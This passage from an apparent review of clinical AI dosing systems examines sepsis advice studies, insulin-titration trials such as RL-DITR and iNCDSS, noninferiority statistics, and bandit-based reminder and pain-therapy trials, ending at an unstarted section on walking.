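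The researchers wrote the recommendations rather than taking them from the AI Clinician. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports that doctors who piloted the cases agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

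Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, which leaves about 13 that they would have let through. The 92% reported in the paper's abstract also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the dose. A senior colleague would probably have caught the error, but on a real ward one may not be available. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors.

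In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to talk the doctor out of their decision. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to its explanations and did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to work out what was wrong. Explanations are often proposed as a way to help doctors catch errors, but they don't seem to have helped here.

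Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe advice may overstate how often doctors would intervene. An extreme overdose is easier to spot than a vasopressor dose that is 30% too high for a particular patient, which looks like any other prescription. The doctors also faced no time pressure or alarms from other beds, and made only one decision per patient.

Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations (about 44 of 152). If doctors reject advice because it is unfamiliar, they will block some of a good policy's benefit along with its errors. Festor and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for users of a system that is better on average but sometimes wrong, when they cannot tell from the system which advice to distrust.

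A larger experiment with a different sepsis system is more encouraging about the doctors. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first checked the system's advice against the records of 6,928 patients. The advice seemed better than the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then asked 228 American critical care physicians to make six complex decisions with one of three types of advice.

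Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed it. With less prescriptive advice, physicians chose the optimal treatment 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a poor recommendation can help by prompting doctors to reconsider. These comparisons don't show how well the physicians would have chosen without advice. But they imply that a policy's score on old records is a poor guide to how well doctors choose while using it, and could be too high or too low.

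### An insulin system built from 12,981 hospital stays

A project in Shanghai ran the most complete sequence of bedside tests of any single project. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The disease makes the body respond poorly to insulin, and many patients eventually need insulin injections. Doctors spend a lot of time repeatedly adjusting each patient's dose.

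The team used the records of 12,981 inpatients, covering 119,941 days of treatment between 2013 and 2021. They divided each day into seven periods, before and after each meal and at bedtime, and used a language model to extract symptoms from doctors' notes. All the patients were on endocrinology wards and had no acute illness or surgery, so they were much more stable than patients with sepsis.

RL-DITR combines a patient model with a policy model. The patient model uses someone's history and a proposed insulin dose to predict their glucose at the next step, and it can repeat this for seven steps, which is one day ahead. The policy model proposes doses. Training rewards it for good glucose levels in the patient model and also teaches it to copy the doses that doctors gave. The copying keeps the doses within a reasonable range.

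The patient model is fairly rough. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 2.28 mmol/L in an external test, while the target range is only 6.1 mmol/L wide (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, or 70 to 180 mg/dL). Like other simulators fitted to hospital records, it can also reproduce confounding in those records.

On past patients, the policy's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units. This difference measures how closely the policy imitated the doctors, though the paper's abstract presents it as superior optimisation of insulin doses. Wang and colleagues also found that glucose was better controlled when doctors' doses had been close to the policy's. This is a concordance analysis, which can mislead here as it did for the AI Clinician.

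### Fifteen physicians and an expert panel

Next, the team compared RL-DITR with 15 physicians on 226 dosing decisions from the records of 40 patients. An expert panel set the reference dose for each.

| | Years of experience | Average error (insulin units) |
|---|---|---|
| Junior physicians (5) | 1–3 | 1.46 |
| Intermediate physicians (5) | 4–7 | 1.27 |
| RL-DITR | – | 1.18 |
| Senior physicians (5) | 8–20 | 0.95 |

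The system's doses were closer to the panel's than the junior physicians' doses were, and the senior physicians' were closer still. The system's reported error was 1.18 ± 0.09 units, so its 0.09 lead over the intermediate group is no larger than the margin. Error here means disagreement with experts, since none of these patients received the proposed doses. An algorithm trained to copy specialists can be expected to agree with them, and if the panel's doses could be improved, a better policy would score worse on this test.

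Experts also reviewed plans for 45 patients without knowing who had written them. They preferred the system's plan to the treating physician's in 64.2% of cases, and in 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. The similar percentages suggest that the experts were fairly consistent, but their preference is an opinion about a plan that no patient had followed.

The team then connected the software to the hospital's information system and asked endocrinologists to judge its plans for 20 current patients. The endocrinologists judged about 70% of the plans acceptable at first review. The share they adopted rose to 77.5% at a second review, which Wang and colleagues interpret as growing trust. Trust might have grown because the doctors saw good results, or because they had become used to the software.

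### Sixteen patients without a control group

In the last stage, RL-DITR's advice guided insulin treatment for five days in 16 people with type 2 diabetes who had been admitted to hospital to control their glucose. They had lived with the disease for 12 years on average. Doctors reviewed every recommendation and accepted 90.2% of them. The main outcome was the change in average finger-prick glucose between the first and last 24 hours of treatment.

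| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose, finger-prick (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Before meals | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| After meals | 12.3 | 9.7 |
| Time at 3.9–10.0 mmol/L, continuous sensor | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 10.0 | 37.5% | 13.6% |
| Time below 3.9 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The 2.5 mmol/L fall in glucose was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Time with low glucose stayed below 20 minutes a day, so the fall did not come with long periods of low glucose. The 14 physicians who filled in questionnaires gave the system an average of 4.14 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.50 for saving time.

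The p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the fall, but the software may not have caused it. These patients went into hospital so that specialists could adjust their insulin, and five days of adjustment normally lowers glucose whoever chooses the doses. They also ate hospital meals, took their injections under supervision and had staff checking their glucose several times a day, any of which could lower glucose without the software.

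How doctors select patients adds to the problem. Suppose someone's daily average glucose is usually 10 mmol/L but swings between 8 and 12. Their doctor is more likely to send them to hospital in a week when it is 12, and a week later it will probably be closer to 10 even if their treatment doesn't change. This is called regression to the mean, and it makes almost any treatment look effective when doctors choose patients because a measurement is high.

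The observed change is therefore the sum of two parts:

$$\text{observed change} = \text{change under usual care} + \text{effect of the algorithm}$$

The trial measured only the total fall of 2.5 mmol/L. If the same ward would have brought the average down from 11.1 to 8.9 without the software, the algorithm accounts for 0.3 of that. If the ward would have reached 8.2, the algorithm made control worse by 0.4. Treating more patients in the same way would give a more precise total but would not show how much of it was due to the algorithm.

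The baseline was the first 24 hours of treatment, so the trial compares patients' last day on RL-DITR with their first, not with their previous treatment. Doctors also changed or rejected about one recommendation in ten, so the result reflects decisions by both the doctors and the software. The doctors may have caught the doses most likely to cause harm.

None of the patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but a group of 16 is too small to show that the system is safe. If one patient in ten had a severe episode within five days, all 16 would still avoid one about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). Five days is also far too short to show any long-term benefit.

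Wang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and say that a large randomised trial across several hospitals would help to determine whether the system works. The trial succeeded as a feasibility study, because doctors used the advice, the software worked with live records and no obvious danger appeared. To measure how much of the 2.5 mmol/L change was due to the algorithm, researchers need to compare these patients with similar patients on the same wards whose doctors choose the doses themselves. The same hospital group has since run a randomised insulin trial.

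## Randomised trials of dosing systems

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the Shanghai hospital group's randomised trial of iNCDSS (insulin clinical decision support system), a different system from RL-DITR. In the trial, iNCDSS was noninferior to senior doctors. This is some of the closest randomised evidence on learned dosing, although iNCDSS did not learn by RL.

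### What noninferior means

A noninferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the usual one by more than a set amount, called the margin, whereas most trials test whether it is better. This design suits a treatment with some other advantage, such as saving doctors' time. Researchers fix the margin before the trial starts. After the trial, they calculate the difference between the groups (new minus usual) with its 95% confidence interval, and claim noninferiority if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin.

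Suppose a non-inferiority trial measures the percentage of time that glucose stays in the target range, with a margin of 6 percentage points. The new treatment passes if the confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 8.0. It fails if the interval runs from −8 to 3, because a loss of 7 points is still plausible. It also passes if the interval runs from −5 to −1, even though it is then almost certainly worse than the standard treatment.

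The margin also largely determines how many patients a trial needs. Peking University People's Hospital's *Protocol and statistical analysis plan supplements for the randomized clinical trial*, written for a Beijing trial of mealtime insulin, gives the standard formula for the number in each group:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{(\Delta - \delta)^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome between patients, Δ is the margin and δ is the assumed true difference, usually zero. The two z values depend on the accepted risks of a false pass (α) and a false fail (β). The Beijing team assumed a standard deviation of 13 points, a margin of 7.5, a 5% risk of a false pass and a 10% risk of a false fail. The formula gives about 52 patients per group, or 104 in total, close to the 106 that the team's software calculated. Halving the margin would quadruple the number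 of patients needed, so researchers have a practical reason to choose a wide one.

Another weakness of noninferiority trials is that anything making the two groups' treatment more alike helps the new treatment pass, whereas in an ordinary trial it tends to hide a benefit. If doctors replaced every unusual recommendation with their own dose, the software would almost certainly pass. Careful teams therefore count how often doctors overrule it.

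### Five days on three Shanghai wards

Between October 2021 and September 2022, Ying and colleagues recruited 149 adults with type 2 diabetes who had been admitted to endocrinology wards to get their glucose under control. Their average age was 64 and their average HbA1c was 9.0%. HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections or surgery during the stay.

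All patients first received insulin for a day. For the next five days, 75 patients received doses recommended by iNCDSS, and 74 received doses chosen by three endocrinologists who each had more than ten years' experience. The software calculated doses for the next 24 hours, and doctors reviewed them on their morning rounds. Patients did not know which group they were in. A sensor recorded their glucose continuously, but neither they nor their doctors saw the readings.

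| | iNCDSS | Senior doctors | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| Time at 181–250 | 15.7% | 18.2% | −2.5 (−6.3 to 1.3) |
| Time above 250 | 4.0% | 4.2% | −0.2 (−2.8 to 2.4) |
| Time at 54–70 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 139.9 | 144.4 | −4.5 (−13.5 to 4.4) |
| Glucose before breakfast (mg/dL) | 131.1 | 142.1 | −10.9 (−21.0 to −0.8) |

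The system met the criterion for noninferiority because the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference in time in range was −2.7 percentage points, within the 6-point margin. The best estimate was 39 more minutes in range per day, with an interval from 39 fewer to 115 more. The abstract's phrase "noninferior or possibly better" is accurate if "possibly" is taken literally, since the p-value for a difference was 0.33. Glucose before breakfast was lower with the system, and the difference was statistically significant, but this was one of many secondary outcomes, which Ying and colleagues treat as exploratory.

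A margin of 6 percentage points would have allowed the software to pass even if patients spent up to 86 fewer minutes a day in range. Ying and colleagues cite earlier studies for the expected average (80%) and standard deviation (12 points), but do not explain why a loss of that size would be acceptable. The software would have passed with a margin of 3 points, so the result did not depend on this choice.

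Patients' results also varied more than expected, with a standard deviation of about 16.6 points. This reduced the trial's chance of passing, if the software and the doctors performed equally well, from the planned 80% to about 58%. The trial passed partly because the software's average happened to be better than the doctors'.

Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations (98.9%), so patients in the software group received nearly all of the doses it recommended. The result was similar among the 68 patients in each group who completed the trial as planned. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but zero cases among the 75 patients on the software is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% over five days.

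### A model trained to copy doctors

Ying and colleagues describe iNCDSS as based on artificial intelligence and machine learning but do not name the algorithm. They refer readers to *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (2023), in which Chen, Chen and colleagues describe building the system from the records of 3,275 inpatients with type 2 diabetes, containing 38,406 insulin entries. The best model was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. They scored it by how far its doses were from the recorded ones, and the root mean square error on the test data was 1.30 units.

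This is supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce known answers, here the doses that doctors had prescribed. The model had no reward and did not estimate how a different dose would affect a patient's glucose. Unless the team replaced the model before the trial, which neither paper mentions, the iNCDSS trial is not a trial of RL.

In RL terms, the model estimates the behaviour policy and recommends the dose it predicts a doctor would give. It can do slightly better than an individual doctor because it is consistent and averages out differences between prescribers, but it cannot discover a dosing strategy that doctors do not already use. Noninferiority is therefore roughly the result to expect from its training, and the high acceptance rate is also unsurprising. RL-DITR's training did include a reward, but no randomised trial of RL-DITR appears to have reported results.

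The earlier paper also shows that an uncontrolled result can mislead. Chen and colleagues gave iNCDSS doses to 23 inpatients for seven days, and their average daily glucose fell by 3.4 mmol/L, from 11.3 to 7.9, compared with a fall of 2.5 mmol/L in a similar study of RL-DITR. When Ying and colleagues added a control group, the software's advantage in mean glucose was 4.5 mg/dL (0.25 mmol/L), and it could have been zero. The two studies measured glucose differently, but most of the 3.4 mmol/L fall would probably have happened with good hospital care alone.

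That first study was meant to have a control group. Its registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Insulin Titration System*, describes a randomised trial of 44 patients, half of them dosed by doctors, but elsewhere gives the recruitment figure as 46. The published study has the same registration number but only a single group of 23 patients, half of 46. Its abstract does not explain what happened to the control group.

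### Choosing the dose for the next meal

The Beijing team used a method closer to RL. Its algorithm recommends the insulin dose before each meal for people with type 2 diabetes who inject several times a day. It first learns a model that predicts the patient's glucose after eating from roughly the previous two hours of sensor readings, the carbohydrate in the meal and the insulin dose. The model forecasts glucose in eight 15-minute steps. It is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty range with every prediction.

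The algorithm then searches for the dose with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty increases as forecast glucose moves away from the target, and increases faster when glucose is too low than when it is too high. The algorithm estimates the penalty for each candidate dose by simulating 1,000 possible glucose curves. A search procedure called Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to pick the next dose to simulate. The chosen dose must be within 3 units of the last dose for the same type of meal, and a further rule reduces it if earlier insulin is still active.

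Like the AI Clinician, this algorithm learns a model of the patient and uses it to find a good treatment. Unlike RL methods, it plans a single dose over two hours and puts no value on the patient's state at the end of that period. Rapid-acting insulin has its strongest effect at about the time the forecast ends, so the algorithm doesn't account for low glucose three hours after lunch. The 3-unit limit and the rule about active insulin offer some protection against such lows.

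Before the trial, the researchers tested the algorithm on 10 virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator, where it performed about as well as a standard dose calculator. The virtual adults had type 1 diabetes, but the trial participants had type 2.

*A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised 119 inpatients with an HbA1c of at least 8% to the algorithm, supervised by a doctor, or to doctors alone. Median time in range was 72.4% with the algorithm and 71.2% without it. The difference was 1.33 percentage points, with an interval from −6.00 to 10.94, so the algorithm met the trial's non-inferiority margin of 7.5 points. The lower limit of that interval is exactly at the 6-point margin used in the Shanghai trial.

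The safety comparison is much less informative than its narrow interval suggests. The median time with glucose below 3.0 mmol/L (54 mg/dL) was 0% in both groups, with an interval for the difference of 0.00 to 0.00. This means only that at least three quarters of the patients in each group had practically no such readings. The remaining patients could have fared quite differently in the two groups without changing either median.

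The original analysis plan was to compare average differences, but the final plan compares medians. The final version also gives the number of patients enrolled and describes the distribution of the main outcome, so the team seems to have chosen the method after seeing at least some of the data. Medians are a reasonable choice for skewed data like these, but a plan fixed beforehand would have been more convincing.

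### Weekly adjustments over twelve weeks

A Canadian trial ran for longer and used a measure with a better-established link to health. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) randomised 84 adults with type 1 diabetes and an HbA1c of at least 7.5%. Everyone wore a glucose sensor and used a phone app that calculated mealtime doses. For half, an algorithm also updated the app's settings and the daily long-acting dose once a week.

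Each week the algorithm fits a model of glucose and insulin to the patient's last seven days of sensor readings, meals and doses, then estimates which settings would have worked best that week. It recommends a mixture of those settings and the current ones, giving the estimated settings more weight when the model fits the data well. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from prior estimates and updates them with new data, so information from earlier weeks carries forward.

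As in online RL, the algorithm adjusts its doses based on their effects. But it does not try unusual doses to learn from them or optimise for rewards beyond the coming week. Engineers would more naturally call it adaptive control.

After 12 weeks, average HbA1c had fallen from 8.6% to 8.1% with the algorithm and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it. The difference was −0.40 points (95% interval −0.75 to −0.05, p = 0.025). HbA1c rose by at least half a point in 2% of the algorithm group and 21% of the control group. This was a superiority trial, and unlike in the two Chinese trials, patients in the algorithm group did better on the main outcome.

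Sensor readings showed no difference between the groups in time in, above or below range, although a lower HbA1c should mean lower average glucose. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small to detect a difference in such variable readings and that the first-generation sensors were inaccurate. Both explanations are plausible, but the true effect could also be smaller than 0.40, given that the interval almost reaches zero.

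The trial also doesn't show whether the benefit came from the algorithm or from more frequent adjustment. The algorithm made 504 recommendations, and participants overrode 41 of them. In the control group, participants and their doctors changed the settings only 65 times. The trial therefore compared weekly adjustment with occasional adjustment, and a nurse who phoned every week to adjust the settings might have done as well. In the Shanghai and Beijing trial, specialists adjusted the control group's insulin throughout, and the software's advantage was small and uncertain.

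### Seven trials in one review

Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched three databases up to 24 July 2026 and found seven randomised trials of such systems, none of which they describe as RL. The trials were too different to combine into one estimate, and the review concludes that AI has not consistently outperformed expert clinicians or established diabetes technology.

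Besides iNCDSS, the seven include two neural networks that control insulin pumps. One learned to copy an existing control algorithm from about 4.5 million simulated days of its operation. It was meant to match the original with less computing time, and it needs about a sixth as much. In 20-hour hotel sessions, patients' glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with the copy and 87.3% with the original. The other network, also a compact version of an existing controller, was tested in only six participants.

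Two of the trials tested mealtime dose advisers that adapt by looking up similar past meals. Neither improved time in range compared with an ordinary calculator. In one, participants accepted 78.7% of the adaptive adviser's meal doses and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, so distrust may have reduced any benefit. The other stopped early because the manufacturer discontinued a device. Another trial compared two pump systems that respond to exercise, and low glucose did not differ significantly between them during a 12-hour clinic session.

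The clearest benefit came from the simplest system, an Amazon Alexa program that asked people with type 2 diabetes for their morning glucose and adjusted their long-acting insulin by fixed rules that clinicians had approved. Over eight weeks, 81.3% of its users reached good glucose control, compared with 25.0% under standard care. Its users had an average of 7.3 dose changes, compared with 1.6 under standard care. This supports the suspicion that frequent adjustment also produced much of the benefit in the Canadian trial. The review included the Alexa trial even though it was meant to exclude systems based only on fixed rules.

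Neither the Beijing trial nor the Canadian one is among the review's seven studies, although both were published before its search. The review therefore omits one of the few learned systems shown to improve HbA1c in a randomised trial.

### What five days of glucose readings can tell a patient

High glucose damages organs over years, and an advantage of 2.7 percentage points over five days adds up to only about three more hours in the target glucose range. Even if that advantage is real, it would not measurably help prevent kidney failure unless it continued long after the patient went home. The iNCDSS trial did not follow patients for that long. On the ward, they ate standard meals and doctors reviewed their doses daily, which few people can expect at home.

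HbA1c after 12 weeks is better evidence. Kobayati and colleagues note that long trials in type 1 diabetes have linked intensive insulin treatment, with a target HbA1c below 7%, to fewer complications. Their own participants still averaged 8.1%, though, and their trial was too short to observe complications. HbA1c is also a surrogate, and the case of rosiglitazone showed that lowering glucose does not guarantee better health.

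Five days is long enough to observe one direct harm, low glucose, and to see whether the software fits into a ward's routine. The ten doctors who used iNCDSS rated it 4.2 out of 5 for saving time, but Ying and colleagues did not measure the time saved.

Such a system may be most useful in hospitals without specialists, where patients could benefit considerably if the software matches a senior endocrinologist. Ying and colleagues tested it only on endocrinology wards, with patients admitted mainly for glucose control, so establishing that benefit would require a trial on general wards.

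### Anaesthesia, warfarin and intensive care

Randomised trials of RL policies outside diabetes have barely begun, and anaesthesia is furthest along. The Clinical Trials Finder entry *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes a trial at five Chinese hospitals of 164 low-risk adults whose procedures are expected to take less than an hour. An RL system controls the anaesthetic ciprofol in one group, and experienced anaesthetists control it in the other.

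According to copies of the entry on the trial-listing sites Veeva, BiotechHunter and Decentrialz, allocation is random and completion was planned for October 2025. The entry was last updated in August 2025 and still listed the trial as recruiting. No results appear to have been published by December 2026.

Its stated hypothesis is that anaesthesia by professionals is not inferior to anaesthesia by the AI model. A trial could confirm this even if the model were far worse than the professionals. The wording is probably a slip, but to support using the model, the researchers would need to test whether it is non-inferior to the professionals.

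A smaller trial in Beijing would show anaesthetists an RL system's suggested doses of propofol and remifentanil, a short-acting opioid, and leave the decision to them. According to MedPath's *AI-Assisted Blood Pressure Control During Anesthesia*, the team planned to randomise 40 patients at two hospitals and had not started recruiting. The entry's description gives the main outcome as the time that the bispectral index stays between 40 and 60, but its formal list of outcomes gives the time that blood pressure stays in a target range such as 65 to 75 mm Hg. If the team does not choose one outcome before recruiting, it could later emphasise whichever shows the better result.

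A new RL system for anaesthesia should have to beat existing automatic controllers as well as manual dosing. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* describes a meta-analysis of closed-loop systems that combined 17 randomised trials with 1,898 patients. These systems adjust the drug automatically from bispectral index readings, and summaries of the meta-analysis do not present them as RL. Patients on these systems spent 17.6% more time in the target range than patients under standard care, and doctors could remove their breathing tubes sooner, according to APSF's *Closed loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia*.

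The University of Louisville registered a randomised trial of RL dosing for warfarin, a clot-preventing drug whose dose needs frequent correction. The trial planned six months of follow-up, and its main outcome was the share of time that patients' clotting tests stayed in the effective range (MedPath, *Reinforcement Learning for Warfarin Dosing*). It never enrolled anyone because the expected funding did not arrive, according to AI Analytics' *Reinforcement Learning for Warfarin Dosing*.

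Searches of trial registries, PubMed and the news up to December 2026 found no randomised trial of an RL policy in dialysis or critical care, although they could have missed small or recent ones. *Effects of Individualized ESA Dosing Recommendations From Anemia Therapy Assistance Software* (Robinson, 2024) describes the closest dialysis study, a randomised pilot of software that recommends doses of anaemia drugs. The software uses a model of the patient's physiology, not RL.

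New RL systems for intensive care are still being introduced with retrospective evidence. In October 2026, a team at Seoul National University Hospital and three American institutions introduced VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that patients whose care had resembled the system's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a Korean group of 283 and 3.1 more in an American group of 1,011. This is another concordance analysis, and no patient had been assigned to treatment guided by VentPilot.

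## Randomised trials of adaptive support: therapy contacts, reminders and activity prompts

Several teams have run randomised trials of online RL systems that pick a reminder, an activity prompt or the length of a therapy call, and learn from what the person does next. These trials are easier to justify than a trial of VentPilot, whose developers would have to persuade a hospital to let software influence how a critically ill patient breathes.

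A badly chosen reminder usually only annoys someone. Zhao notes that digital support can permit rapid randomisation that would be unethical for a high-risk treatment. Feedback also comes quickly, because a step counter or an electronic pill bottle shows within a day whether the person responded. There are also many decisions to learn from, as Oralytics, which prompts people to brush their teeth, makes 140 decisions per person, compared with 13 in an average sepsis stay.

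These systems also avoid the main problem with hospital records, which is that unrecorded signs of illness can influence the choice of treatment. Here the algorithm makes the choice, partly at random, and can store the probability it used, so researchers know the behaviour policy exactly. The weakness is that the reward is usually a short-term behaviour such as walking. Zhao treats whether improving that behaviour leads to lasting health as a separate question.

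### How a bandit chooses a message

Most of these systems are contextual bandits, algorithms that repeatedly choose among several options and learn how well each one works given the person's state, such as yesterday's step count. Unlike Q-learning, a contextual bandit optimises only the next reward and ignores how today's message might affect the person's response next week, so it can learn from less data.

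Thompson sampling is a common way to make the choice. Suppose that each morning a bandit sends either message A, which reports yesterday's steps, or message B, which suggests a walk in the park. A message succeeds if the person then walks more than usual. So far A has succeeded 6 times out of 8, and B 2 times out of 4. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It works out which success rates are plausible for each message. If it began by treating all rates as equally likely, its estimate is now 70% for A and 50% for B, with more uncertainty about B.
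2. It draws one plausible rate at random for each message, say 62% for A and 66% for B.
3. It sends the message with the higher draw, which here is B.
4. It records whether the person walked more than usual, and updates the plausible rates for B.

The plausible rates follow a Beta(7, 3) distribution for A and a Beta(3, 3) distribution for B. The draw for B is higher on about 20% of mornings, and the algorithm then sends B. If B succeeds, its chance of being sent the next morning rises to 29%, and if it fails, the chance falls to 12%. An algorithm that always sent the message with the better record would keep sending A and might never gather enough data to show whether B was better.

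To use context, the algorithm replaces these counts with a regression model. When the choice is between sending a prompt and sending nothing, the probability of sending it is

$$\pi_t = P\big(f(s_t)^{\top}\beta > 0 \mid \text{data so far}\big)$$

Here f(s_t) lists facts about the person at decision t, and β holds the model's weights, so their product is the extra reward expected from the prompt. If the model estimates that an evening prompt adds 4 seconds of brushing, with a standard error of 5 seconds, the algorithm sends it with about 79% probability. If it estimates that a morning prompt shortens brushing by 2 seconds, with a standard error of 4, the probability of sending it is about 31%.

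### Therapy calls for chronic back pain

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for chronic pain teaches people to manage pain through activity, relaxation and changing how they think about it. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) is the protocol for a trial in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. It cites a survey in which half of VA facilities had no pain-focused psychological service. The standard course of CBT is ten weekly sessions, but some patients improve after one or two, so the researchers wanted an algorithm to decide each week who needed a therapist's time.

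Patients in the algorithm's group answered a short automated phone call every day about their steps, sleep, mood and pain. Each week the algorithm recommended a 45-minute call with a therapist, a 15-minute call, or a recorded message from a therapist based on the patient's reports. It learned from the progress of the patient and of similar patients. The protocol used step counts as the reward, but by the time of the trial the reward also included how much pain interfered with the patient's life, according to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022). The algorithm had the data it needed for 94% of its decisions.

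The team offered the comparison group ten 45-minute calls with a therapist. Patients in both groups received a manual of coping skills and a weekly walking goal 10% above their recent average. The team randomised 278 patients in a ratio of 1.4 to 1, with more in the algorithm's group so that the system had more people to learn from. Their average age was 64, and 89% were men.

The main outcome was the score on the Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire, which measures how much back pain limits everyday activities. Scores run from 0 to 24, and higher scores mean more disability. The completion rates below come from the University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids*, and the other results come from the trial's abstract, as reproduced by Neuroscience News.

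| Outcome | Algorithm | Ten therapist calls | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability score at 3 months (main endpoint) | – | – | −0.72 (−2.06 to 0.62) |
| Disability score at 6 months | – | – | −1.24 (−2.48 to 0) |
| Disability improved by at least 30% at 6 months | 37% | 19% | p = 0.01 |
| Pain intensity improved by at least 30% at 6 months | 29% | 17% | p = 0.03 |
| Completed all ten weeks | 82% | 57% | – |

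The algorithm's programme met the criterion for noninferiority at both three and six months. At three months, the interval rules out a loss of more than 0.62 points on the 24-point scale, which is strong evidence that saving time did not leave patients with more disability. The evidence that they did better is weaker, because the interval at six months ends at zero and the average differences in pain intensity and pain interference were not significant. Patients also knew whether they were talking to a therapist or listening to a recording, which can affect questionnaire answers.

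Therapists spent less than half as much time on the algorithm's group as on the comparison group, according to the abstract. Healio gives a figure of 30%, measured against weekly 45-minute calls. Over ten weeks, the algorithm's patients would have needed about 135 minutes each instead of 450. The abstract's figure is probably more modest because many comparison patients stopped before the end. John Piette, who led the trial, said that the same therapists could treat twice as many patients. Where therapists are scarce, that could help people who now get no therapy.

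Before the trial, simulations by Piette and colleagues suggested that the algorithm would achieve 93% of the standard programme's gain in physical activity with 44% of the therapist time. The simulations assumed that anyone who responded to a recorded session would also respond to a longer one, so they were unlikely to show the lighter programme doing better. In the trial it may have done slightly better. The most likely reason is that more patients finished it, since a recorded message is easier to fit into a working week than a 45-minute appointment.

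If so, the benefit may not depend on learning. The trial had no group that received the same three kinds of contact at random or on a fixed schedule, such as three long calls, then three short ones, then recordings. Patients in the algorithm's group also got daily monitoring calls, which may help by themselves. An earlier VA trial, *Interactive Voice Response-Based Self-management for Chronic Back Pain*, had compared automated calls and recorded weekly feedback with in-person therapy in 125 patients, so a version without the algorithm was feasible.

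The trial therefore tested the whole programme against full-length therapy, and it is the best evidence in this field on that comparison. It measured disability and pain, which patients care about directly, and followed patients for six months. Piette and colleagues acknowledged that they made some design decisions with incomplete information and that other choices might have given different results.

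### Reminders to take diabetes pills

REINFORCE tested daily text messages for people with type 2 diabetes whose HbA1c was at least 7.5%. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, randomised 60 patients at a Boston hospital, 29 to the messages and 31 to no messages. Everyone received electronic medication bottles that recorded when they were opened. The learning algorithm's reward was the share of the previous day's doses the patient had taken.

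A contextual bandit chose the content of each message. The message could stress the benefits of taking the pills or the dangers of missing them, mention loved ones, give the number of days the patient had taken them that week, or include a question. The system then picked a matching text at random from a bank of 128.

Over six months, patients who received messages took 74.3% of their doses and the others took 67.7%, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. The published standard deviations, about 30 points in each group, give a 95% interval of roughly −9 to 22 for this raw difference. After adjustment for baseline characteristics, the difference rose to 13.6 points, with a reported interval of 1.7 to 27.1 and p = 0.047. An interval consistent with that p-value would start just above zero, so the lower limit may be a misprint. Adjustment is reasonable when small groups differ by chance, but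 a result that depends on it this heavily is fragile. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so the trial was much less precise than they intended.

Lauffenburger and colleagues also report that the messages worked much better in patients whose HbA1c was below 9%. They call this analysis exploratory, and they give the effect as 36.6 points in the abstract but 33.6 in the results.

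As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison with no messages cannot show whether personalisation helped. Ordinary text reminders improve pill-taking in many trials. As evidence that the algorithm learned, the researchers point out that message content explained more of the daily variation in pill-taking as the trial went on. But the algorithm chose that content using what it knew about each patient. If it sent more feedback to people who already took their pills, the content would predict pill-taking without causing it. The article reports no effect on HbA1c, so it does not establish whether the extra pills improved the patients' diabetes.

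### Walking with diabetes and depression

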